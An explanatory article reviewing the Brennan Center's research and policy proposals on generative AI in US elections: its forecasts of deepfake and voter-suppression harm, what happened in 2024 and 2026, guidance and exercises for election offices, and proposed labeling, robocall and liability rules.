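# The Brennan Center's research on generative AI and elections

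## The program and its forecasts of harm

The Brennan Center for Justice is a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law that works on voting rights, campaign finance, criminal justice and civil liberties. Since 2023, its Elections and Government Program has published research on what generative AI could do to American elections. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) reprints the Center's description of itself as "part think tank, part advocacy group". The Center takes its proposals to Congress, state legislatures and the courts. Because it asks lawmakers to act on the danger it estimates, there is good reason to check its estimates against what later happened, though not to dismiss them.

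Lawrence Norden leads the program. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that much of its work is on election security and technology, in partnership with election officials. He said the program took up AI partly because false stories about elections have led to threats of violence against those officials. Mekela Panditharatne, a lawyer at the Center, wrote or co-wrote its main risk analyses between 2023 and 2025. The Center later began testing AI products itself, and Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) presented some of that work to a wider audience in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

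States and localities run American elections, including presidential ones. State law sets most of the rules, and county or city election offices register voters, run polling places and count ballots. Dates and procedures therefore differ from place to place, and a small local office often has to correct false rumors about them. Generative AI is software that is trained on large collections of existing material and produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that convincingly shows something that did not happen.

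### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

In February 2023, just before Chicago's mayoral primary, a video spread in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to shrug off police killings. The voice was faked, probably with AI. Panditharatne and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, opened their Brennan Center paper *How AI Puts Elections at Risk* (2023) with the episode and based two causal arguments on it.

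In 2016, Russian state-affiliated organizations employed hundreds of people, on a monthly budget of more than a million dollars, to try to influence the US presidential election. The two authors argued that with generative AI, a campaign of that size or larger would need a fraction of the staff and less money. It would also be harder to spot, because AI could avoid the clumsy translations and misused idioms that had often given the earlier Russian material away.

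The other argument was that American election falsehoods are repetitive, which makes them easy for generative models to imitate. These models do best when the output resembles their training data, and material from the web already includes many false stories about rigged voting machines, crooked mail ballots, and ordinary glitches recast as plots. Photographs of discarded mail ballots, for example, were used to distort the story of both the 2020 and 2022 elections. The argument is sound but incomplete, because falsehoods that return every two years are also easy to anticipate, and the authors asked AI developers to build filters for these stories.

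The Brennan Center also warned of the "liar's dividend," a harm that doesn't require a successful fake. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In 2018, for example, Gabon's government released a video to prove that its absent president was alive, and opponents called it a forgery, though it was probably real.

For a cheap forgery to change an election, someone has to make it, it has to reach voters, they have to believe it, and enough of them then have to vote differently or stay home. In 2023 the Brennan Center had good evidence that people were making forgeries, some striking anecdotes about these reaching voters, and very little evidence that forgeries changed how or whether people voted. In one of the anecdotes, an AI-made video of President Biden announcing a military draft started as an acknowledged deepfake, lost its label, and led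 to a misleading tweet with more than 8 million views.

The Brennan Center widened the inquiry that November by launching "AI and Democracy", an essay series with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how generative AI could help or harm democracy. The Brennan Center's *Technology and Elections Experts on AI’s Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023) lists political advertising, fundraising, election administration and voter suppression among its subjects, and its contributors included a former head of elections in Virginia.

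Days later Norden (2023) gave a written statement, *AI Insight Forum*, to a Senate forum on AI. He sorted the risks into five areas: election information, election administration, election security (cyberattacks and the impersonation of officials), voter suppression, and public participation in policymaking. As a precedent for the last, he cited the millions of comments that bots sent the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 in the names of invented citizens who wanted net neutrality rules repealed. Investigators could recognize many of the comments by their identical sentence structure, which a modern language model would avoid. Norden argued that the threats were mostly old ones that AI would make faster, larger and more sophisticated, so Congress should deal with the underlying problems too.

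In one example, he went further than the evidence supported, writing that generative AI had possibly skewed Slovakia's national election. A fake recording of a party leader discussing vote-rigging had appeared shortly before the vote, and the party lost. But the Munich Security Conference reviewed the case and called the recording's role in the defeat uncertain.

### Voter suppression and the New Hampshire robocall

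*Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*, Panditharatne's April 2024 brief for the Brennan Center, concerns a different mechanism, voter suppression, which means deterring or preventing eligible people from voting. It can work without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. During Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls told people that voting would take place a day later than it did. Even a candidate's committed supporters would have missed the chance to vote if they believed the call.

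Panditharatne used a recent example, in which voters received calls in a cloned version of Biden's voice on the eve of New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Biden's supporters were running a write-in campaign for him, but the calls urged people not to take part and to "save your vote" for the general election, though voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the scheme. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. She called the scheme the first known use of AI voice cloning at significant scale to deter American voters.

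The robocall is strong evidence for the cost argument, since it shows that AI had made a suppression attempt cheap, though the $1 paid only for the voice. The calls reached up to 25,000 voters, by the Munich Security Conference's count, through automated dialing, which campaigns had used for years. Neither figure measures how many people stayed home. The price and the reach would have been the same whether one recipient in a hundred obeyed, which would have suppressed up to 250 votes, or nobody did.

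The brief also covers mass challenges to voter registrations. Before the 2022 election, a handful of activists in Georgia challenged close to 100,000 registrations after crudely matching names against address lists and other public data. Panditharatne expected such challenges to multiply with tools such as EagleAI, which matches voter records against unreliable sources, including scraped obituaries, and fills in challenge forms in a few clicks. These challenges can do harm without persuading any voters, because election offices must check each claim and eligible people must defend their registration.

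Her claims about persuasion were more cautious than those in the 2023 article. She wrote that AI would not "magically transform" the power of disinformation, because partisanship and access to reliable sources also shape beliefs. She cited a study that cast doubt on GPT-4's ability to tailor messages to individual voters, and granted that there was limited evidence that foreign campaigns had changed recent American election results. Her main argument was that even a tiny effect might matter when multiplied across millions of people.

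### What happened in 2024

In February 2025, Panditharatne and colleagues answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the fears had been overhyped. The worst cases had not happened, and they thought it a stretch to say that AI had transformed the election. But foreign adversaries had filled copycat news sites with what looked like AI-written stories, campaigns had put out misleading deepfakes of politicians, and activists had used AI in voter suppression efforts. Some uses were harmless or helpful, such as translating campaign material.

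Other observers reported similar findings. GZERO Media's *How US adversaries are messing with the election* reports that American intelligence agencies found Iran using AI for fake posts and articles on divisive subjects such as the war in Gaza, and China using it to inflame disputes over drugs, immigration and abortion without targeting the presidential race. Russia reportedly doctored speeches by Kamala Harris. But the Atlantic Council (2024) judged that few deepfakes had the impact observers had feared, and that audiences treated most of them more like memes than evidence. It quoted an August 2024 report in which Microsoft saw many operators returning to older techniques, such as simple edits, real footage with false descriptions, and trusted logos added to false information.

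The Center's "yes and no" is fair. People used generative AI to deceive voters, as forecast, but the serious consequences that were also forecast did not occur, at least in any form that anyone measured.

### The case against alarm

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think that the second failure was predictable. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, start from how little any political message achieves. Spending on the 2024 American elections passed $15 billion, of which $1.35 billion went on online ads at Google and Meta during the presidential race (the Brennan Center's own figure, as it happens). For all that money, the measured effects are small:

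- A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in general elections at zero. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero.
- An eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters produced differences in turnout that were real but very small.
- When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

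If professionals with billions of dollars barely sway voters, cheaper messages should not sway them much either. Voters already have party loyalties and social ties, and most new material never reaches them because they have far too much to look at. Simon and Altay add that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more in recent elections than AI did.

This objection is a serious problem for the persuasion forecasts. The 2023 argument was mainly about cost, but if attention is the scarce resource, making content cheaper to produce changes little. The objection is weaker against the suppression forecast. Advertising experiments test whether people change their minds, whereas a false polling date only has to be believed. The average effects of zero also come from general elections, where party labels strongly influence votes, while New Hampshire's election was a primary.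 Part of the objection still applies, because a false date has to reach people and they have to keep believing it after it is corrected.

Simon and Altay also warn that talk of AI distracts from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. This is a rather weak criticism of the Brennan Center, since those are among its main subjects and Norden's Senate statement closed with a list much like theirs. They also worry that alarm about AI may itself lower people's trust in democracy. That is more awkward for the center, which fears a loss of trust in elections and so has to consider whether its own warnings add to it.

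### The trial-period answer and the 2026 midterms

The Center replies that 2024 came too early. Panditharatne and colleagues described that year's uses of AI as "piloting" and expected AI to become a regular part of both attacking and defending elections within a few years. They noted forecasts that American companies would widely adopt AI in the second half of the decade. By this account, AI use should have grown by 2026, and if the early date had kept the harm small, the harm should have begun to grow too.

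The first forecast has held up. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million before the November 2026 midterms, 220 ads in all, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considers the new figure too low because AI is hard to detect. Campaigns have also begun to talk to voters through chatbots. Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that this could spread false information or promises the candidate never endorsed.

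It is harder to tell how much voters themselves use AI for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Yet in a survey of voters by a political consultants' foundation, also reported by Xinhua, about two in five had received election details through an AI search summary. Both figures can be right, because search engines show AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them.

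The record on foreign influence is long but inconclusive. In September 2026 the Center published *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, in which its researcher Derek Tisler looked for signs of new tactics by foreign adversaries in threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors. Such reports cover only what the companies caught and chose to publish. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a detailed threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned.

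Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian group ran a sham research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The group used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of the claims in them spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group's AI-written social media comments drew few likes or replies.

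Both operations show capable adversaries using AI, but neither is good evidence about the midterms. The Russians were mostly attacking Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and the Iranian articles were about the conflict between Iran and the United States. AI also did less of the work than the headlines suggested. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, yet Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. OpenAI itself concluded that both operations closely resembled those from before the AI age, with some of the workflow made easier. Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), seems to have reached only small audiences.

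A case in Texas more closely matched the Center's fears. On October 20, the day after early voting began there, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's falsehoods. Claims that might otherwise have faded on social media could therefore also reach voters through tools that many of them use to look up facts.

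Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that AI ads had failed to sway the electorate. One victory proves little, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without the fakes. But AI advertising, at $137 million, is past the experimental stage, and 2026 provided no clear support for the second prediction, that harm would grow along with use. A month before the vote, DiResta (2026) took a similar position on foreign campaigns in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that AI can increase their quantity and quality but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

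The Center does have one good reason for caution if few influence operations are discovered. Fewer people are looking for them, so a low count is poor evidence that few took place. In July 2026, the Center warned in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* that the administration had cut the staff and closed the centers that tracked foreign disinformation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that people in the field described weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry.

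The trial-period explanation is becoming less convincing. After the midterms, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads, as the Center had said about 2024. People can give that explanation after any election in which little happens, unless they say when the learning will end. The 2025 agenda came close to naming a date when it pointed to the second half of the decade. On that timeline, the 2028 presidential election will be too late to count as a trial.

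## Guidance for election offices

The Brennan Center has written guidance for election offices on two kinds of risk from AI. Outsiders can use AI to impersonate staff, steal their passwords or overwhelm offices with paperwork, all of which was already possible but took more effort. The offices' own AI tools can also make mistakes, such as treating an eligible voter's signature as a forgery. Officials can follow much of the advice about attacks without waiting for anyone else, but following the advice about their own tools depends far more on legislators and federal agencies.

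### The Arizona exercise

In December 2023, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, hosted a two-day tabletop exercise, in which people rehearse their response to an invented crisis. His office ran it with the Brennan Center; the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit that studies future technologies; and the Elections Group, which advises election officials. The fullest account is in *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024).

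Participants came from 14 of Arizona's 15 counties. Most worked in ten teams, each responsible for a fictional county and given a security budget that was deliberately too small. The organizers then tried to collect passwords with emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office. They also used a cloned voice to tell offices to keep polling places open because of a court order that did not exist. AI-made photographs on social media appeared to show an election official involved in a crime. The organizers created all of these attacks with free or cheap tools that required no special skill.

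They also made deepfake videos of Fontes, with his consent, from material on his X account. In one, which Howard (2024) described to California legislators in *Testimony of Liz Howard*, the fake Fontes explains the threats that AI poses. Harris and colleagues think fakes of local officials could be harder to debunk than fakes of presidents, because few voters know enough about election procedure to notice mistakes. A few minutes of footage from an old council meeting would be enough to make such a fake.

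The organizers mostly did not reveal which material was fake until the end of the second day. By then, many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking messages in group chats with state officials and the police. This suggests they learned, but the exercise was not an experiment, and people who know they are in a rehearsed crisis become suspicious anyway. The exercise also could not test whether training against phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) works, because the organizers assumed it does and removed the phishing attack from the game of any team that paid for the training.

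### The seven preparations

In May 2024, Harris and colleagues turned these lessons into a guide with seven preparations, and matched them to invented attacks.

| Preparation | What the office does | A threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what AI can do | Staff try the tools and watch demonstrations | Phishing emails full of accurate personal details |
| Control the online presence | Moves its website to a .gov address, claims social media accounts, searches for impostors | A copied website showing false results |
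| Prepare rapid communications | Practices posting a message on every channel within 30 minutes | A deepfake of an official giving false voting instructions |
| Adopt security practices | Uses password managers and multifactor authentication, and keeps staff phone lines separate from public ones | Stolen passwords, or AI-made calls that jam the public lines |
| Build ties with local media and other partners | Gives journalists and community groups its official contact details early | False reports of immigration agents at polling places |
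| Create escalation plans | Keeps a contact list, on paper as well, of whom to alert | Posts calling for armed protest at polling places |
| Prepare legal support | Asks a lawyer in advance which laws apply | A flood of public records requests |

The last threat is an older problem that AI can make worse. Since 2020, activists have sent identical records requests to many election offices, which could coordinate their replies. With AI, activists can word each request differently, so each needs its own reply.

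The guide advises election offices on how to handle suspicious calls. Suppose that on election day a polling place manager gets a voicemail in which the county's election director orders an extra hour of voting. Weeks earlier, the office gave its staff a number to call about unusual or urgent requests, and they agreed on a code word in person. Before acting on the message, the manager calls the number to ask whether the order is real. If someone claiming to be the director comes on the line, she asks for the code word or poses a question that only the director could answer. If the order is false, she saves the voicemail, and the office alerts its lawyer and the authorities and publicly repeats the correct closing time.

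This procedure works no matter how convincing the fake is, because nobody has to judge whether the voice sounds right. The guide's tips for spotting deepfakes, such as looking for lips that don't match the words or odd shadows on the face, will become less useful as the technology improves. Harris and colleagues themselves warned that no detection method was foolproof.

The other difficulty is staffing. The authors recommend a communications lead with a support team and an on-call schedule. That may suit a big county, but nearly half of election offices have at most one full-time employee, and almost a third have none, according to the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023).

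### Paper ballots and AI-assisted cyberattacks

In that 2023 report, the Center argued that the best defense against AI-assisted attacks was to finish adopting measures that experts had recommended for more than a decade. AI can write a better phishing email, but a stolen password is not enough to enter an account with multifactor authentication, which also requires something like a code sent to the user's phone. Recovery plans that include backup copies of the voter list and printed ballots let people keep voting if an attack still takes the technology down.

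Paper ballots limit the damage a successful attack can do. Malware might change the totals a counting machine reports, but it cannot alter ballots that voters have already marked. Officials can count a sample by hand, compare it with the machine's figures, and examine the remaining ballots if the two disagree. This check works however skilled the attacker is, so better AI does not weaken it.

Paper ballots can reveal a wrong count only if someone checks them. The Center estimated that 93 percent of voters used paper ballots in 2022, but eight states required no audit after the election. Of the other 42, only 33 required people to check ballots by hand, and five required risk-limiting audits, which use statistics to choose a sample large enough to confirm the winner. Paper ballots also don't protect registration databases or results websites. An attack on either could cause long lines or rumors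 of fraud even if the count was right.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, an AI model that can find software flaws that even the most experienced experts would miss. The company withheld it from the public but gave access to technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure so they could fix their own systems first. In the Center's response, *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026), Derek Tisler wrote that the new danger differed only "in degree" from what officials had prepared for. Some security experts with access to Mythos had said that human researchers could have found the same flaws. Tisler noted that nearly every vote now has a paper record and that most states protect their registration databases with multifactor authentication and regular backups. He also asked Anthropic to extend its protective work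 to election software.

This argument is convincing for vote counts but less so for everything else an office runs, because a difference in degree can be serious for an office with no full-time staff. If amateurs can do what once took a foreign intelligence service, more offices will face attacks they cannot handle. Tech Policy Press' *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* is more pessimistic than Tisler. It argues that deepfakes and disinformation have received most of the attention and funding, leaving too little for the fragile technology that elections run on.

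Tisler seems to see this weakness too, since his main request is for steady funding. In the 2025 agenda, Panditharatne and colleagues calculated that states received only a quarter as much security funding in the four years before the 2024 election as in the previous four, when Congress provided $805 million. They recommended that states hire "cyber navigators", experts who help local offices. Illinois spends about $1.1 million a year on ten of them for its 102 counties, and they estimated that similar support nationwide would cost $34 million. That is cheap for election spending, and it would address the staffing problem more directly than another checklist would.

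### AI inside the election office

Much of the AI in election offices is non-generative software that they have used for years to filter spam, manage voter lists and make a first check of signatures on mail ballots. In the agenda's chapter on election administration, Panditharatne and colleagues focus on uses where a mistake could deprive someone of their vote.

Election offices can use software to maintain voter rolls by looking for duplicate registrations or for people who may no longer be eligible, but a false match can lead an office to remove an eligible voter. Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* (2024) cites a Wisconsin study in which this kind of list maintenance wrongly flagged Black voters more than twice as often as white voters, and Hispanic voters almost twice as often.

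Election offices can also adopt unreliable tools that activists use. Columbia County in Georgia voted to test EagleAI, the program activists have used to challenge registrations, although the chairman of the State Election Board had warned that it might violate state law. According to ABC 17 News' *We're already seeing more creative efforts to make it harder to vote*, Georgia's elections director said the program "draws inaccurate conclusions" and presents them as evidence of wrongdoing. Panditharatne and colleagues want a person to review every AI-assisted removal of a voter from the rolls. They would also ban bots from filing challenges and require private challengers to have firsthand knowledge of the voter.

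Signature matching affects more people, because some states use it to check every mail ballot. A scanner captures the signature on the envelope, and software compares it with the one on file. Accuracy varies widely between systems, and ballots from young, elderly, disabled, nonwhite and first-time mail voters are rejected more often.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small error rate adds up. Suppose a county receives 200,000 mail ballots, all honestly signed, and the software wrongly flags 2 percent of them, or 4,000. If human reviewers clear nine in ten of these, 400 valid ballots still face rejection. If the reviewers are inclined to trust the software and clear only half, 2,000 do. The overall error rate can also hide differences between groups of voters. If 20,000 of the ballots come from first-time mail voters, and the software flags 6.5 percent of theirs and 1.5 percent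 of everyone else's, the overall rate is still 2 percent. But first-time mail voters cast only a tenth of all the ballots and nearly a third of the wrongly flagged ones.

The agenda's safeguards apply at different points in this calculation. Bias tests would reveal the 6.5 percent, and training the software on more signatures from the affected groups might lower it. Monitoring would show whether the 2 percent was rising. A bipartisan team would have to agree before rejecting a ballot, which should help keep the final number closer to 400 than to 2,000, provided its members understand the software's limits. Voters would then get notice and a chance to fix the problem. More lenient software rejects fewer honest voters' signatures but accepts more forged ones, and Panditharatne and colleagues do not say what error rate is acceptable or how an office should weigh wrongful rejections against forgeries.

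Some offices also use chatbots to answer voters' questions. Brookings warns that a chatbot could send a voter to the wrong polling place, where they might have to cast a provisional ballot, which officials must review before deciding whether it counts. A mistake on an official site may be worse than the same mistake by a commercial chatbot, because the Center tells voters to look for reliable answers on .gov sites. Brookings describes a sensible precaution in California, whose election chatbot directs people to official pages when it answers.

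### Audits, vendors and authentication marks

Panditharatne and colleagues would require regular independent audits of AI systems that flag voters for removal, verify identities or answer questions about voting. They do not trust vendors to certify their own products, because some vendors have misled officials about reliability and local offices lack the expertise to check their claims. Federal officials would use the audit results to publish lists of suitable and unsuitable systems. Offices would also report failures to a central database, so that other counties using the same product could learn about them.

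The Brennan Center also wants independent federal oversight of election system suppliers in general, with minimum security standards, certification and continuing reviews. A careless supplier can put an election office at risk even if the office protects its own accounts well.

The Brennan Center also recommends digital authentication marks for official content. The office would attach provenance data to a photo or video when creating it, recording where it came from and any later edits. A journalist could then confirm that a video came from the county. A missing mark is suspicious only if the office marks everything it publishes and people know to look for the mark, which is why the Center pairs the idea with public education. It estimated that a national campaign to inform voters about AI risks would cost $126 million.

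Most of this needs action by people outside election offices. A bipartisan Senate bill for voluntary federal guidelines on AI in election administration passed committee in 2024 but never reached a floor vote. The agenda, published in February 2025, also assigned much of the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that had been helping election offices with security. CISA halted its election security work the next month, as Shorman reported in *Local election officials worry about federal cuts to security, survey shows*.

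### The loss of federal support

CISA had offered free threat briefings, scans for software weaknesses, training and help during attacks. Norden told a House committee in *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026) that CISA had carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local offices in 2023 and 2024. CISA also funded the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which offices in different states warned one another of attacks. The administration ended that funding, cut CISA's election services, and dismissed or put on leave the experts who ran them. Many of the escalation plans in the 2024 guide direct offices to one or both organizations, so offices that followed the guide had to rewrite their contact lists.

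The Center asked officials about the effects in *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026). It emailed 8,760 local officials in January and February 2026, and 834 responded. The Center weighted the results by region and jurisdiction size, and they have a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the roughly one in ten officials who replied were more worried than the rest, the weighting can't fully correct for that.

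Three-quarters of respondents said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to address the federal cuts. Norden reported that only 6 percent thought the state and local response had fully made up for them. Satisfaction with federal support had fallen from 52 percent in 2024 to 45 percent.

Sixteen percent of officials said they used AI in their work, up from 5 percent in 2024, mostly for social media posts and graphics. The true figure may be higher, since some officials may not think of signature-matching software as AI. Vendors had approached 19 percent with AI products. The share wanting government guidance on AI rose from 31 to 46 percent over the same two years. This increase supports the Center's general case for standards more than its case for any particular one.

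Norden doubts that election offices would get the help back even if the money were restored. He told Hendrix that many officials "wouldn't take it" because they no longer trust the federal government and the people they used to work with have left. His best example is Arizona, where CISA had taken part in the 2023 exercise. When hackers broke into the state's candidate website in June 2025 and replaced candidates' photos with images of Ayatollah Khomeini, Fontes delayed telling CISA. He said his office had lost confidence in CISA's ability to work in good faith. Officials had another reason for caution after Raw Story's *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026) reported that political appointees had asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it.

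Events in the fall partly supported Norden. CISA released a new election security plan 40 days before the midterms, which officials said was too late (ABC News, 2026, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late*). But Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep, some election officials say*). Distrust evidently did not stop even Fontes's state from wanting help in an emergency. Funding could therefore restore some services, but probably not election offices' habit of calling CISA early.

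### Evidence that the guidance worked

There is some evidence that people took up the Brennan Center's ideas. Howard testified that the Center had run exercises with officials across the country, and Arizona held several more simulations in 2024. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) drew on similar exercises in five states. Arizona State University has launched an AI and elections lab, which the Brennan Center describes in *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026) as in line with its recommendations, without claiming credit for it.

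It is harder to credit the Center for better security in the offices themselves. In the 2026 survey, 80 percent of officials planned to coordinate with law enforcement before the midterms, as the guide recommends, but years of threats were reason enough to do that. CISA and others had also long promoted multifactor authentication. The Center's figures offer a baseline for measuring progress. In 2023, for instance, it found that only one in four election office websites used a .gov address. A new count would show how much that had changed, but not why.

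None of this shows whether prepared offices handle attacks better. The 2025 breach in Arizona shows that rehearsals don't keep hackers out, but the guide was mainly meant to help offices limit the damage, and a single case without a comparison is little evidence of whether it does. A state could test this directly at fairly low cost by training some of its polling place managers, placing unannounced cloned-voice calls to both trained and untrained managers well before an election, and counting how many in each group check the caller's order before obeying it.

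## Proposals for deepfakes, disclosure and liability

A well-prepared election office can respond to a deepfake, but it has no power over the campaign that paid for it or the company whose software produced it. The Brennan Center wants new laws to cover both. In a 2023 Senate statement, Norden asked Congress to make political advertisers label misleading AI-made images, video and audio. A month later, *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*, a paper by Weiner and Norden for the Center, discussed the regulation of political deepfakes in more detail. Hasen (2023), an election law scholar, wrote in a blog post that the paper echoed many recommendations from his book *Cheap Speech*.

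Panditharatne and colleagues set out the full program in the 2025 agenda. In one chapter, they ask governments to create advisory councils, hire AI experts and write rules for their own use of AI. In another, they propose letting agencies disregard public comments that bots submit under false identities, and giving real constituents more ways to be heard. The proposals below would put duties on campaigns, callers, technology companies and people who try to stop others from voting.

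### What the Center would require

| Proposal | Who must comply | What it covers | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on manipulated media | Candidates, parties, political action committees (PACs) and other paid political advertisers; large platforms for some content | Images, audio and video that would seriously mislead a reasonable viewer | Add a plain disclaimer; platforms also detect and label fakes |
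| Labels on bots | Candidates, parties and PACs | Chatbots that converse with voters, and automated accounts that pose as people | Tell voters that software is behind the messages |
| Ban on vote-suppressing deepfakes | Anyone | Fake scenes of faulty voting equipment, blocked polling places or officials obstructing voters | Do not knowingly spread them to deter voting in the 60 days before an election |
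| Robocall consent | Political and commercial callers | Automated calls, including those with AI-generated voices | Get consent that specifically mentions AI; get consent for political robocalls to landlines too |
| Published data | Large social media companies, search engines and AI developers | Election deepfakes, blocked election questions and training data | Publish quarterly reports and disclose training sources |
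| Reasonable care | AI developers | Foreseeable harm to voters and elections | Take care to prevent it or face lawsuits |
| Clarified Section 230 | Generative AI companies | Lawsuits over what their models produce | No new duty, but the companies lose a possible defense |

The labeling rule covers content that someone has artificially generated or substantially modified, whatever software they used, if it would leave a reasonable viewer or listener with a "significantly different understanding" of the speech or events shown. A campaign would not have to label a photo it had brightened with AI, but it probably would have to label a video in which it had used ordinary editing software to attach an opponent's answer to a different question. The disclaimer can simply say that the video has been manipulated. Panditharatne and colleagues would apply the rule to people who pay to influence voters,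 or whom campaigns pay to do so, because a rule for ordinary citizens talking about politics would be easier to challenge in court.

The labeling rule for chatbots has become more relevant since it was proposed. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that sound like a candidate, text with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. A label would only partly address Bayar's worry about unauthorized promises. A voter who knows she is texting with software still can't tell whether the candidate supports what it promised her, and the rule would not require the campaign to correct an unauthorized promise.

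Existing rules require callers to get consent before using an AI-generated voice in robocalls to mobile phones. But callers often infer that consent when a voter has given a campaign her number. In August 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring callers to tell people in advance that their consent includes AI-generated calls, and the Center wants that rule to cover political calls. Political robocalls to landlines, which Americans over 65 use disproportionately, face few limits.

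The two liability proposals depend on each other. If someone uses an image generator to make a fake photo of election workers burning ballots and posts it on a social network, Section 230 generally protects the network because a user supplied the photo. It may not protect the company behind the generator, since the law covers content "provided by another information content provider" and the company's own model generated the picture. Courts haven't settled the question, so the Center wants Congress to consider specifying that Section 230 doesn't protect AI companies in such cases.

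Without that defense, the company would still win in court if it owed voters no legal duty. The duty of reasonable care would create that obligation and let affected people and attorneys general seek court orders and civil penalties. Panditharatne and colleagues do not explain what reasonable care would require of developers who publish their models for anyone to download, although they acknowledge that users can easily remove those models' safeguards.

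### Four invented cases

Suppose a Senate campaign runs an online ad with a recording of its opponent, altered so that she seems to promise to close rural hospitals. Under the Brennan Center's proposal, the campaign would have to label the ad because a reasonable viewer would believe she had said it. Once labeled, the ad would be legal, however dishonest. The Center concedes that some viewers will miss the label and that people can edit it out. An unpaid supporter who made the same video would have no duty to label it, and voters would have to rely on the platform to detect it.

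If, two days before the election, someone posted an AI-made video that falsely showed floodwater blocking an open polling place, the 60-day ban would apply, whoever the person was. Voters and voter assistance groups could sue, and attorneys general would have to correct the falsehood if election officials could not do so adequately. But a plaintiff would have to prove that the person knew the video was fake and meant to keep people from voting. Neighbors who shared it in good faith would not break the law, which is fair, though they might spread it further than its maker did.

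In both cases the developer of the AI tool might also be liable, for instance if it let users make deepfakes of candidates without a watermark, a signal in the file that marks it as AI-made.

Obvious satire should be safe without a label. If a video shows the governor as a Roman emperor feeding taxpayers to lions, no reasonable viewer will think it happened. But a satirist who uses a realistic voice and a plausible setting must guess whether a court would find the joke obvious. Panditharatne and colleagues say only that there "could be a case" for exempting some parody and satire.

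The rules work worst against forged documents. An anonymous account could post a memo, supposedly from a state election office, reporting 40,000 ineligible people on the voter rolls and a decision to let them vote. Nobody would have to label it, because no paid advertiser is involved. The 60-day ban would not apply, because the memo shows no faulty equipment, blocked polling place or obstructive official. The Center also supports broader laws against lies about where, when and how to vote, but the memo gives no false voting instructions. Platforms' detection tools may not help either, since anyone can type a memo without AI.

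The Center's remaining suggestion is that lawmakers consider narrow bans on content meant to cast false doubt on the electoral process, such as fake scenes of illegal vote counting. Such a ban might cover the memo, but the Center offers no detailed wording for one, which is a significant gap. In the Tech Policy Press article *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence for election-night conspiracy theories. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people had used AI during the June 2026 primary to alter footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud.

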